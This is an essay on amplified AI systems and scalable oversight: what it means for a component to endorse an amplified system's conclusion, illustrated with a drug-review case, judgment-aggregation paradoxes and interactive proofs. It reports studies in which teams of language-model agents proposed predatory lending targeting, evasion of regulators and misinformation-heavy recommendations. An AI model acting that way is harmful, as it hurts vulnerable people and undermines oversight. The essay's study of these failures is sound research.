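# What it means for a component to endorse an amplified system's conclusion

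## Amplified systems, their components, and the claim that alignment is inherited

An amplified system is a reasoner made up of many runs of a weaker reasoner, called the component. The component may be a person with an hour to spare or a language model that handles long documents poorly. The usual method is to split a hard question into easier ones, give each to a separate run, and combine the answers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea in the 2010s as a way to build AI systems that outperform people and still do what people want. Much of the case for it rests on the claim that alignment is inherited, meaning that if every component is aligned, the whole system should be too. That claim often relies on another, that the components would endorse the system's conclusions. "Endorse" can mean several different things, and the strength of the argument depends on which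 one its defenders mean.

### How amplification works

Christiano illustrates amplification with a person who wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. She has twenty seconds and a question-answering program, A, which replies that it doesn't know. She then asks A how to quantify solubility, and it answers that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She asks how much of each dissolves in a liter, and A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. She divides and reports that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. Christiano writes A⁺ for the person and the program together. A⁺ answered a question that A could not answer alone, although A supplied every fact in the answer. The person chose which facts to ask for and did the division.

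Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, introduced a notation for this step and tested it. Their Amplify^H(X) is an expert H working with several copies of a model X. H poses subquestions one at a time, X answers each, and after a fixed number of rounds H gives the final answer. In one test problem, a permutation σ shuffles 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after k shuffles, for k up to 63. The decomposition uses the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). To find where x goes in 2k shuffles, H asks where it goes in k, then where the item at that place goes in k more. If the number of shuffles is odd, H adds one more shuffle. Five halvings reduce 63 to 1, and H can look up the result of a single shuffle.

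On this puzzle and four like it, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But H in these experiments was a hand-written program, which has no opinion about the final answer, and the experiments didn't test whether people can split up messy real questions.

Language models can now do the splitting themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design in which the input sits outside the model in a programming environment, and the model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and calls a model on each piece. The researchers tested this on OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 queries whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in a long dataset. A single run of OpenAI's GPT-5 almost never gets these right, and scored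 0.1 out of 100. With one layer of calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini the score was 58, and with three layers it was 76. Some of that gain doesn't come from amplification, since the programming environment without any calls to other models already raised the score to 43.9, but the rest is still large.

Christiano describes the result of endless amplification as an idealized process he named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In this process, a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgment. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it using an operator, Amp(M), which represents a human answering a question with access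 to a model M. If developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M), the process tends towards the fixed point M = Amp(M). This fixed point is HCH, an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. Reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

Nobody will ever run HCH, so it serves as a target to approximate. Shimi (2021) observes in *Epistemology of HCH* that some researchers treat it as a philosophical abstraction of good judgment, while others treat it as a rough blueprint for an AI system. The first group considers it an open question whether HCH is aligned with the human inside it. The second group assumes that it is, and asks how closely and efficiently one can approximate it. Much of the confusion about inheritance probably arises between these two groups.

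In distillation, developers train a faster model to imitate the amplified system's answers directly, and that model can then serve as the component in the next round of amplification. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *AgentArk*, where they train the reasoning of several debating models into the weights of one.

### Why the whole might inherit anything

The inheritance claim says that if the components are aligned, the amplified system is aligned too. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, argues for it using the example of a personal assistant. A person trains a model to do an assistant's work as she would do it herself. She then runs many copies at once and combines what they produce. One copy schedules a client's meetings, another orders the client's lunch, and another balances the budget. Each copy still makes each decision as a human assistant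 would, so Cotra writes that "we can hope" the larger system preserves alignment. Cotra also treats this preservation as an assumption, listing it among the properties that the scheme seems to need.

Others put it more firmly. Hubinger is optimistic about HCH because it contains only humans and developers control what those humans do, so all the optimization in the system should come from the humans. He adds that a lot depends on which humans they are and what policy they follow. Cotra expresses the rationale as a hope, but Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, summarize it without that qualification: human supervision is the origin of every capability and behavior in the stronger AI, and this ensures alignment.

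It is hard to see how origin alone could ensure that. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, gives a counterexample in which an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes raising the number of views as a subgoal. A second group pursues that subgoal competently, without knowing how it relates to revenue, and triple-counts all the views. Each agent has done its job in good faith, but the total is useless to the operator. The FAQ calls it an open question how to increase the capabilities of aligned agents without introducing misaligned behavior. Work on teams of language models has not answered it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", and *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) takes the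 single agent's behavior as the standard to which teams should return. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that even an aligned collective can do harm once it interacts with institutions and changing incentives.

If inheritance is not automatic, something else must ensure that a system built from aligned components is itself aligned. Endorsement is a natural candidate because of what "aligned" means here. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition concerns motives, so an assistant who buys apples because he wrongly thinks his employer likes them is aligned but mistaken. A system of aligned components can therefore reach a false conclusion and still count as aligned, and a component's disagreement with the system does not by itself show that the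 system is misaligned.

A tree of several hundred short runs has no obvious motives beyond those of its members, and Christiano says it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. One can still ask the members whether they would endorse the system's conclusion, and some arguments make the answer part of a definition of alignment that builds up one step at a time.

### The drug review

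Suppose a drug regulator has 400 trial reports on a migraine drug and one trusted reviewer. It can somehow make as many copies of her as it likes, but each copy has only one working day. One hundred copies read four reports each and record how many patients took the drug, how many took a placebo, and how many in each group suffered serious liver injury. Other copies add up the counts and check for errors. A final copy reads the totals and writes the recommendation.

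The totals are 120 injuries among 100,000 patients on the drug and 40 among 100,000 on the placebo. The system concludes that the regulator should withdraw the drug. No copy who read reports saw anything like these totals. Four reports contain, on average, about one injury on the drug and fewer than one on the placebo, which looks like bad luck. When the regulator gives a single copy all the reports and one day to form a view on her own, she reads a handful, finds that the drug works and that there were one or two isolated injuries, and says that it should stay on sale.

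If she had said "withdraw" instead, the regulator could have just asked her, and amplification would have added nothing except perhaps some confidence in the conclusion. Since she said the opposite, amplification did contribute something, but it is unclear in what sense the conclusion is hers. Copies of her did all the counting and adding, yet she rejects the resulting recommendation. Someone who wants to argue that the system is aligned because she is aligned therefore can't rely on her agreeing with its conclusion.

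This is less paradoxical than it may seem. People often come to hold views they would have rejected earlier the same day, and we still count the new views as their own. But a person ordinarily gets from the old view to the new one through steps we can describe. The regulator's system produced the new view without taking any single copy through such steps, so a defender of the inheritance claim has to say what would take their place.

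What her disagreement reveals about the system also depends on the kind of conclusion she rejects. The claim that the drug triples the rate of serious liver injury is factual, so if she rejects it after a correct count, she is wrong, and we learn little about the system from her refusal. Whether the regulator should withdraw the drug is a question about what to do. Answering it requires weighing eight extra injuries per 10,000 patients against relief from migraine, and no count settles how to weigh them.

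Christiano and colleagues make the same observation about comparing two designs for a public transit system. Copies of a model can estimate costs and likely usage, but combining the estimates requires value judgments about how much each benefit counts and what risks are acceptable. Their scheme has no outside measure of a good answer, only the standard implicit in how the human decides to combine the subanswers. So her endorsement matters far more for the recommendation than for the injury rate. In practice her views on the two are hard to separate, since she may be resisting the withdrawal only because she doubts the injury count.

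### What it could mean for her to endorse the withdrawal

Endorsing a conclusion is also different from believing it. Fleisher (2018), in *Rational Endorsement*, describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies the bright colors of a Madagascan moth. Most of her colleagues think the colors warn off predators, and she finds this more likely than the rival theory that the moths are signaling to each other. But few people are working on the signaling theory, so she defends it in print and plans her research around it. Outside work she admits she doesn't believe it. Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement and thinks it is rational, because inquiry goes better when somebody champions the neglected theory.

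His sense of the word is too permissive for the regulator, who would not want a reviewer to champion a withdrawal she thought was probably mistaken. But his separation of endorsement from belief applies here too. Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept, and a reviewer's signature on a withdrawal order raises much the same question. She might sign, and rely on the conclusion in her later work, while part of her still expects the drug to be harmless. Or she might believe every number in the summary but refuse to sign because she thinks patients should decide about the risk for themselves.

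It can also be unclear whose endorsement is at issue. This is hardly a problem in HCH, since everyone in the tree is Hugh, but a system that someone might actually build has more candidates. To save labor, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, then used it in place of H to generate the training data. A conclusion could thus be endorsed by the original human, by a model that imitates her, or by the model that answers the subquestions.

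How much an endorsement counts depends on which component gives it. A distilled model has learned to reproduce the amplified system's answers, so it tends to agree with them whether they are good or bad, and its agreement is almost no evidence that they are good. The system is supposed to be aligned with the original human, so her endorsement is the one that matters, and a copy's or a model's counts only as far as it indicates what hers would be. Even exact copies can disagree if one has read four reports and another has seen the totals. In the drug review, the fair test is whether the conclusion would be endorsed by a fresh copy who has the reviewer's knowledge and values but took no part in the work.

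For such a copy, endorsing the withdrawal could mean four things. *Advance agreement* means that she would have recommended withdrawal herself if asked alone, before seeing any of the system's work. The case stipulates that she would not have. *Informed endorsement* means that she accepts the withdrawal once she has seen the reasoning behind it, from the counts in individual reports to the final weighing of injuries against relief. *Idealized endorsement* means that she would accept it after reflecting under specified ideal conditions, such as having every relevant fact and unlimited time to read all 400 reports. *Deference* means that she adopts the conclusion because she trusts the system that produced it, whether or not she can follow its reasoning.

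## Agreement in advance: the component would have said the same

Advance agreement is the easiest of the four meanings to state. Let A(Q) be the component's answer when it works on a question Q alone, and let A⁺(Q) be the amplified system's answer. The component agrees in advance if A(Q) = A⁺(Q). Two prose answers rarely match word for word, so the equals sign here means agreement in substance. The definition also has to specify what "alone" allows, including how much time, since a reviewer with a week may answer differently from one with a day. In the drug review, the copy working alone had one day and said "keep", so the system's conclusion in favor of withdrawal fails the test.

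Someone could reasonably hold that on certain questions an amplified system should agree with what its component would have said, and that a disagreement there is a sign that something has gone wrong. Nobody would require this agreement on every question, since A⁺ would then be the same function as A.

### The case for asking first

Anyone can check for advance agreement. The regulator runs the component once on its own, which takes little compute compared with the full system, and compares the two answers. She doesn't need a theory of what the reviewer would think under ideal conditions, or to judge whether the reviewer has followed a long argument.

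Answering in advance also prevents the system's explanation from influencing the reviewer's answer. A system with hundreds of copies could probably find an argument that would talk one tired reviewer into a false conclusion. Großmann argues, for a related reason, that people should judge alignment against intentions or other targets that they fixed beforehand, because otherwise they can describe almost any harmful result as unintended once it has happened. He compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an act by what was knowable at the time. The worry also applies to results that seem good, since a reviewer who has committed to nothing can persuade herself that whatever the system produced is what she wanted all along. Fixing an intention is different from fixing an answer, though, because the reviewer can intend to protect patients long before she has any idea whether that means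 withdrawing this drug.

Advance agreement seems to work best for value trade-offs that one component can grasp. Before the counting starts, the regulator could ask the reviewer how many extra cases of serious liver injury per 10,000 patients would be too many for a drug that relieves migraine. She can answer that in a day without reading 400 reports. If she says five and the system then finds eight, "withdraw" follows from her own limit, even though she would have said "keep" if asked about the drug directly. If the system had instead recommended keeping the drug because a copy somewhere in the tree had set the limit at twenty, the regulator would have good grounds to object without relying on anyone's opinion of the system's reasoning.

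### Teams of models measured against one model

Shen and colleagues (April 2026) used a standard close to this one to study teams of language models. They gave 12 tasks to a single model and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten were requests to a consultancy, each based on an enforcement action by a different US federal agency, and the other two were software tasks. In one consulting task, a bank wants higher lending profits, and in its data the most profitable customers are often poor or minority borrowers who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. Working alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to help target these people and offered a different plan. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding them by zip code and added a documentation scheme for use against regulators.

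Several models graded the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using a rubric adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The solo proposals scored 2.92 points higher on average than the teams'. Some of the gap came from refusals, which score close to the maximum and were more common from the solo model. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also preferred the solo work, giving it an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' work. They rated 74 proposals, but each had only one rater, so disagreement between raters couldn't be measured.

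A newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap between the solo agent and the team on two tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy task, and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a task about treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the remaining task, in which a news recommender had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, the solo agent and the team both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.14. Using better components therefore sometimes makes the team behave like a single component, and sometimes improves both by the same amount.

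OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no such gap in the main comparison, but only because the single agent scored about as badly as the team. The absence of a gap means only that the team does about as well as its component, and both may do badly. This is not an objection to the inheritance claim, which assumes that the components are aligned.

*Aligning AI Teams*, by four of the same researchers, follows this up with five Anthropic models and teams of one project manager and eight coders on the software tasks. In the sepsis task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program is supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000, but no program can do both on this data. The recommender task has the same structure. Its target is five million views with at most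 5% misinformation, but even a perfect ranking by popularity would reach only 4.3 million. In both tasks, the agents have to decide which goal to sacrifice and by how much.

The table shows how many percentage points the teams fell below the solo agent on safety. Safety means the share of sepsis cases caught in one task, and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the other.

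| Model | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who knew how the model behaved alone and how its team did on the recommender would have had no warning about the sepsis result.

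To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm, and tried to fix it. In a regression on the sepsis runs, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the solo agent's advantage over the team. On the recommender, they accounted for only 16%, and that result was not statistically significant. The teams seem to have done worse on sepsis largely because each agent looked after its own module and left the whole program to others, but this seems to explain little of their worse performance on the recommender. The 84% isn't a causal estimate, since the researchers assigned the team designs at random but only observed how the agents behaved within them.

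Neither review by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's safety score by about 32 points. The solo agent scored only 24 points above the ordinary team, so the repaired team was safer than the component working alone. Requiring A(Q) = A⁺(Q) would count this improvement as a failure, because it rules out departures in both directions. That would be odd, so the component's solo result is better treated as a minimum for the team to meet.

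The researchers write that they chose the solo agent as their target because it reflects how a "fully-informed and aligned decision-maker" would handle the trade-off. That is believable in their software tasks, where one coder can read the whole task, knows both goals, and can run the finished program to see whom it misses. The lone drug reviewer is not fully informed, which is the reason for making copies of her.

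Both studies compare the score of one agent's work with the score of a team's work. Neither measures what a component thinks of the team's output, and nobody asked a fresh solo agent whether it would accept the team's bank proposal. Models may well accept what they wouldn't have produced. In one recommender run, an agent that had written a balanced algorithm approved a colleague's strategy for maximizing misinformation. Equal scores can also come from different answers, since two programs that each catch 24 of 28 sepsis cases may miss different patients. The results are good evidence that a team can behave worse than its members on tasks that one member could have handled, and the standard is sensible for those tasks. They are much less informative about tasks that no member could have handled.

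### When every component rejects the conclusion

On larger tasks, a procedure can be sound at every step and still reach a conclusion that none of its components would have reached. Suppose the regulator will withdraw the drug only if three things are true: the drug causes the liver injuries (p), the injuries are usually permanent (q), and no warning label would prevent them (r). Three copies of the reviewer have read different evidence, and each doubts exactly one premise.

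| | p | q | r | p and q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Copy 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Copy 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Under the premise-based procedure, the group votes on each premise separately and derives the conclusion from the results. Every premise wins by two votes to one, so the drug comes off the market even though all three copies think it should stay on. None of them has made a logical mistake, and they all agree on the rule that links the premises to the conclusion.

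*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) gives the same pattern for three judges deciding whether a defendant owes damages. The pattern is a harsher version of the discursive dilemma, because everyone, not just a majority, rejects a conclusion whose premises have majority support. The premise-based procedure is known for this defect, and *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that it violates even unanimity, the requirement that a group accept whatever all its members accept. Other procedures have the same defect, and *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) lists six that fail even a weak form of the requirement.

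In the mirror case, any one of the reasons is enough to support the conclusion, rather than all of them being required. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, imagines three legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Each legislator rejects the other two reasons, so every reason loses by two votes to one. If the legislature decides by voting on reasons, it leaves the habitat unprotected even though every member wants to protect it.

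Unanimous rejection is probably uncommon in large groups, but the milder clash between the premise-based result and a majority vote on the conclusion can be common. List shows that if there are three premises, and each member independently accepts each one with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.79, the chance of a clash approaches certainty as the group grows. This happens because most members accept any given premise, but fewer than half accept all three.

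A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem in general either. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) proves an impossibility theorem about groups that judge logically connected propositions. No procedure can handle every combination of consistent individual judgments, give all members equal weight, apply the same rule to every proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. The premise-based procedure doesn't apply the same rule to every proposition, since it never puts the conclusion to a vote.

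Nehring looks at what it would take to respect unanimity. If the conclusion needs all three premises, the group can require more than two thirds of the votes for each. When all three pass, fewer than a third of the members have rejected each one, so at least one member must accept all three. This rule works when the conclusion needs every premise, but it fails when any one premise is enough. It also fails when a decision requires some minimum number of criteria, more than one but fewer than all of them. If there are four or more criteria, any reasonable rule that settles each one separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict, unless one member dictates every result. In an amplified system, that would mean a single component's answers decide everything, so the system would not amplify the component at all.

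One way out is to let the conclusion influence the premises, but this is a problem for anyone who wants to trust the subanswers. Nehring describes a rule that always respects unanimity and applies it to seven judges. When two of them change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, the panel reverses its finding on whether he was negligent, although no judge has changed her mind about negligence. An amplified system that worked like this would adjust its injury count to suit its recommendation.

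### When the departure is an improvement

This shows only that a system can disagree with its components without making a logical error. Whether it should disagree depends on which is more likely to be right, and we can calculate that in a simple case. Suppose three components judge whether "p and q" is true. Each is right about each premise with probability 0.7, their errors are independent, and the four combinations of true and false for p and q are equally likely.

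If both premises are true, a lone component must judge both correctly to reach the right conclusion, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If exactly one is true, the component is wrong only if it accepts both, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so it is right with probability 0.79. If neither is true, it is right with probability 0.91. The probability that at least two of three components are right about a given premise is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Replacing 0.7 with 0.784 gives the figures for the premise-based system, which decides each premise by majority. The last column gives the figures for the three components voting directly on "p and q" instead.

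| What is true | One component | Premise-based system | Vote on "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Exactly one | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Average over the four states | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The system and any given component disagree about 19% of the time, and the system is right in two thirds of those cases. Someone who insisted on advance agreement, and used the component's answer whenever the two differed, would lose the whole improvement in accuracy from 0.75 to 0.81.

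The average gain comes from pooling three opinions, and a direct vote on the conclusion achieves it equally well. Splitting the question helps specifically when both premises are true, raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.49 to 0.61. *Democracy and Argument* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2004) found more generally that the premise-based procedure is clearly better at reaching the truth without any mistakes on the way. If only the final answer matters, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable.

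The advantage of splitting can grow very large with group size. List considers members who are right about each of two premises with probability 0.65, and who therefore recognize a true conjunction only 42% of the time. With 101 such members, a direct vote would accept a true conclusion in about 6% of cases, while the premise-based procedure would accept it in more than 99%. When the conclusion is true, most of the components would almost always be wrong about it, although each is fairly good at judging the premises.

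The system's conclusion has less support when all three copies reject the withdrawal. If each copy has a reliability of 0.7 and a premise starts at even odds, two acceptances and one rejection leave the premise 0.7 likely, because one acceptance cancels the rejection. Three such premises are all true with probability 0.7³, or 0.34. The drug should probably stay on sale, and withdrawing it is a mistake that any of the copies could have pointed out. The conclusion is more likely than not only if the copies' reliability is above about 0.79.

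With more components, the same pattern of votes supports the system's conclusion. If ten of 30 copies doubt p, ten doubt q and ten doubt r, each premise wins by 20 votes to 10. At a reliability of 0.7, the probability that all three premises are true is then more than 99.9%. Each copy would still have said "keep the drug" and would almost certainly have been wrong.

The calculation assumes independent errors, but copies of one person are likely to make the same mistakes. If the reviewer tends to mistake gallstones for drug injuries, so does every copy of her, and 30 votes may be little more reliable than one. The assumption is most plausible when the copies disagree because they have read different reports, as in the drug review, and least plausible when they all apply the same habits of judgment to the same material.

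### Where agreement in advance is a fair demand

A system can fairly be held to its component's answer when the component can consider the whole question at once, and sometimes a component judges the whole better than the parts. List gives the example of a space agency's board deciding whether a shuttle is safe. Experts may sense that something is wrong without knowing which part is at fault. Suppose one of three parts is faulty, and each of three experts has a 60% chance of suspecting a fault but is equally likely to blame any of the parts. An expert working alone raises the alarm 60% of the time. If the board votes on each part separately, a majority blames the same part only 31% of the time.

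Some of the failures that Shen and colleagues describe are of this kind. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns about the consulting proposals, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work without considering them. A single agent always saw the whole request. When a team proposes something that the same model would have refused to do alone, and the team has no extra information, the disagreement is a good reason to suspect the team.

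The demand is also fair when the components' own wishes are what counts. Nehring describes two investors who will each put in money only if a venture has at least a 10% chance of success. The venture needs two independent things to go well. One investor gives them chances of 90% and 10%, and the other gives 10% and 90%, so both put the chance of success at 9% and want to decline. Averaging their estimates for each premise gives 50% and 50%, which implies a 25% chance of success and a recommendation to invest. Nehring thinks the unanimous refusal should normally win if the money is theirs. The three employees in Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), a retelling of an example of Pettit's, are in a similar position. Each reason for giving up pay to fund a safety measure has majority support, but all three employees would rather keep the pay, and it is hard to see on whose behalf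 anyone would overrule them.

Nehring argues that if the two investors are instead trustees for a child, their preferences carry no weight of their own. Their role is to supply judgments, and the group may be right to invest even though both would decline. He finds this odd, because a trustee acting alone would be right to follow her own estimate and decline. What responsibility requires of the group can therefore differ from what it requires of each member. So for an amplified system, A(Q) and A⁺(Q) can differ even though the component and the system have each answered as they should.

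The copies of the drug reviewer are much more like trustees than investors, since none of them will take the drug. Their unanimous "keep it" would matter only as evidence, and it is poor evidence about the injury rate because each copy has seen about one injury. Requiring advance agreement on that rate would prevent the regulator from learning anything a single reviewer couldn't have found in a day. The same goes for the final recommendation, insofar as it depends on the rate. But the reviewer could think properly on her own about her limit of five extra injuries per 10,000 patients. If the system quietly replaced that limit with twenty, it would depart from her judgment without having learned anything she didn't know.

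The reviewer's limit covers only the trade-off that the regulator thought to ask about. Suppose the count shows that nearly all the injuries happened to patients who were also taking a common painkiller. The regulator could then warn patients not to combine the two drugs, as an alternative to withdrawal, but the reviewer hasn't said in advance how much to rely on patients reading warnings. The regulator can ask a fresh copy of the reviewer, but she will have to tell the copy what the system found.

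## Accepting the conclusion after seeing the reasoning

Once a copy of the reviewer has heard what the system found, she can no longer agree in advance, but she can still give informed endorsement. To do so, she has to see the reasoning, which consists of the subquestions, their answers, and the steps that combine those answers. Her endorsement counts even if she rejected the conclusion an hour earlier, as long as she accepts it now because she finds the reasoning good, whoever produced it.

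On this reading, the component can learn from the system. When the reviewer sees the totals of 120 and 40 injuries, she can also see that no handful of reports would have revealed the difference, and she can drop her earlier view. She can also refuse to endorse a conclusion if she disagrees with an assumption behind it. For example, the system might recommend a warning about the painkiller instead of a withdrawal, on the assumption that nine in ten patients will follow the warning, while she expects half of them to throw the leaflet away.

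### Why checking can be easier than finding

Many arguments are easier to check than to find, which is the best reason to hope that a component can accept a conclusion she could not have discovered. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand means trying the primes in turn until the 23rd, 83, divides it, but confirming that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. One hundred copies of the reviewer each spent a day reading trial reports, but a fresh copy can add up their 400 pairs of counts in a spreadsheet in minutes and use the rest of her day to compare a few dozen entries with the reports.

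People may also be better suited to the checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people evaluate arguments put to them better than they evaluate their own. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, describes the goal that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, it should rest on a context in which "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The model would be a tool for reaching that understanding, and people would not have to defer to it much.

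Checking sometimes takes a lot of work, though. One multiplication shows that 8,051 has a factor, but somebody has to read the reports again to confirm that the copies missed no injuries.

### Google DeepMind's standard for amplified oversight

Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods in which AI systems help people supervise AI systems. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) aim for feedback as good as a human overseer could give if she knew every reason behind the system's answer and could think about the right decision for as long as she liked. They illustrate the difficulty with a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo plays better than any human, so the person cannot judge the move just by comparing it with her own choice.

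This standard combines two of the four meanings of endorsement. It takes understanding all the reasons from informed endorsement and unlimited reflection from idealized endorsement. A reviewer could have one without the other. She might understand every count and still weigh migraine against liver injury badly because she is tired. Or she might have unlimited time to think about the drug and reach a sound view by herself, without learning that one copy left out a report because its result was inconvenient. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) draws a similar contrast between a supervisor's immediate reaction and her "extrapolated volition", roughly what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer.

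Shah and colleagues require only that the feedback be "as good as" it would be if somebody understood all the reasons. A developer could therefore meet the standard in principle even if no human had ever given informed endorsement to a hard conclusion. One way they suggest to approach the standard is to train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. They add that people may be biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case developers would have to model the bias and correct for it.

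### Five years of reasoning and an hour to read it

Informed endorsement in the plain sense, where one component reads the whole argument, soon becomes impossible as the argument grows. Suppose each question splits into ten subquestions, for four levels below the root. The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 nodes. If each node takes an hour of reasoning, the whole tree takes 11,111 hours, or about five and a half years at 2,000 working hours a year. A component with one hour to read the tree has about a third of a second for each node.

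Even if every node came with a summary that took one minute to read, she would need 185 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work, to read them all. She could read only the ten answers directly below the root, at six minutes each, but the component at the root has already done that. On that basis, she can accept only the conditional claim that if these ten answers are right, so is the conclusion. Every component could honestly accept the conditional claim at its own node without anyone having judged the argument as a whole.

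A tree of 11,111 nodes need not be a sign of bad decomposition, even if good arguments are usually short, because an argument that is short for the system can be long for the person. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version that a human can judge may have so many steps that an AI system couldn't feasibly write it out, even when the version that an AI can judge is quite short. The same happens between people. Barnes and Christiano observe in *Debate update* that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in any reasonable time, write an argument that supports such confidence in steps a layperson can verify. The expert relies on concepts the layperson lacks, and she trusts them because of long experience, which she can't easily turn into premises.

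### Ninety-nine percent sure, a hundred times over

Even a component with enough time to read everything could find no objection to any step and still have reason to doubt the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If she is 99% sure of each step and her errors are independent, the probability that all the steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she should think the argument probably contains a mistake. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, she would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step. If the argument needed all 11,111 nodes in the tree, she would have to be about 99.999% sure of each.

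The 37% figure assumes that her errors are independent. If they would all occur together because they share one cause, she can be 99% sure of the whole. If each error made the others less likely, the probability that the whole is correct could in principle fall to zero.

Philosophers know a version of this as the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains errors, since every long book does. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet her beliefs cannot all be true. In the earlier example of three copies voting on three premises, the conflict arose between copies whose own opinions were consistent, whereas here it arises within one careful person. A component can therefore rightly accept every step of an argument and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

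How much this matters depends on how the conclusion uses the steps. If the reviewer is 99% sure of the counts from each of 400 reports, she should expect about four reports to contain mistakes, and there is less than a 2% chance that none do. If each mistake adds one false injury to the drug's total, correcting four of them reduces the difference between the two groups from 80 to 76, which hardly affects the case for withdrawal. The difference would fall to her limit of five extra injuries per 10,000 patients only if 30 of the 120 recorded injuries on the drug were false. So she can be confident of the conclusion while being almost certain that some step is wrong. In a chain of deductions, where each line depends on the one before, a single mistake can leave the conclusion unsupported.

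### Checking a few points instead

Even if nobody can read the whole argument, somebody may be able to test it. Computer scientists have studied one such procedure, the interactive proof, since the 1980s. A verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) give the two standard requirements in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier will reject it with high probability whatever the prover does.

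In a well-known example, a prover tells a color-blind verifier that one of two balls is red and the other green. The balls look the same to her. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks the prover whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same color, the prover could only guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, she can be almost certain that the balls differ, although she still can't see the difference.

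If the verifier has polynomial time, meaning time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and the prover has unlimited power, such questioning lets her settle every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer would take. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE, and they believe it includes many that she couldn't settle alone.

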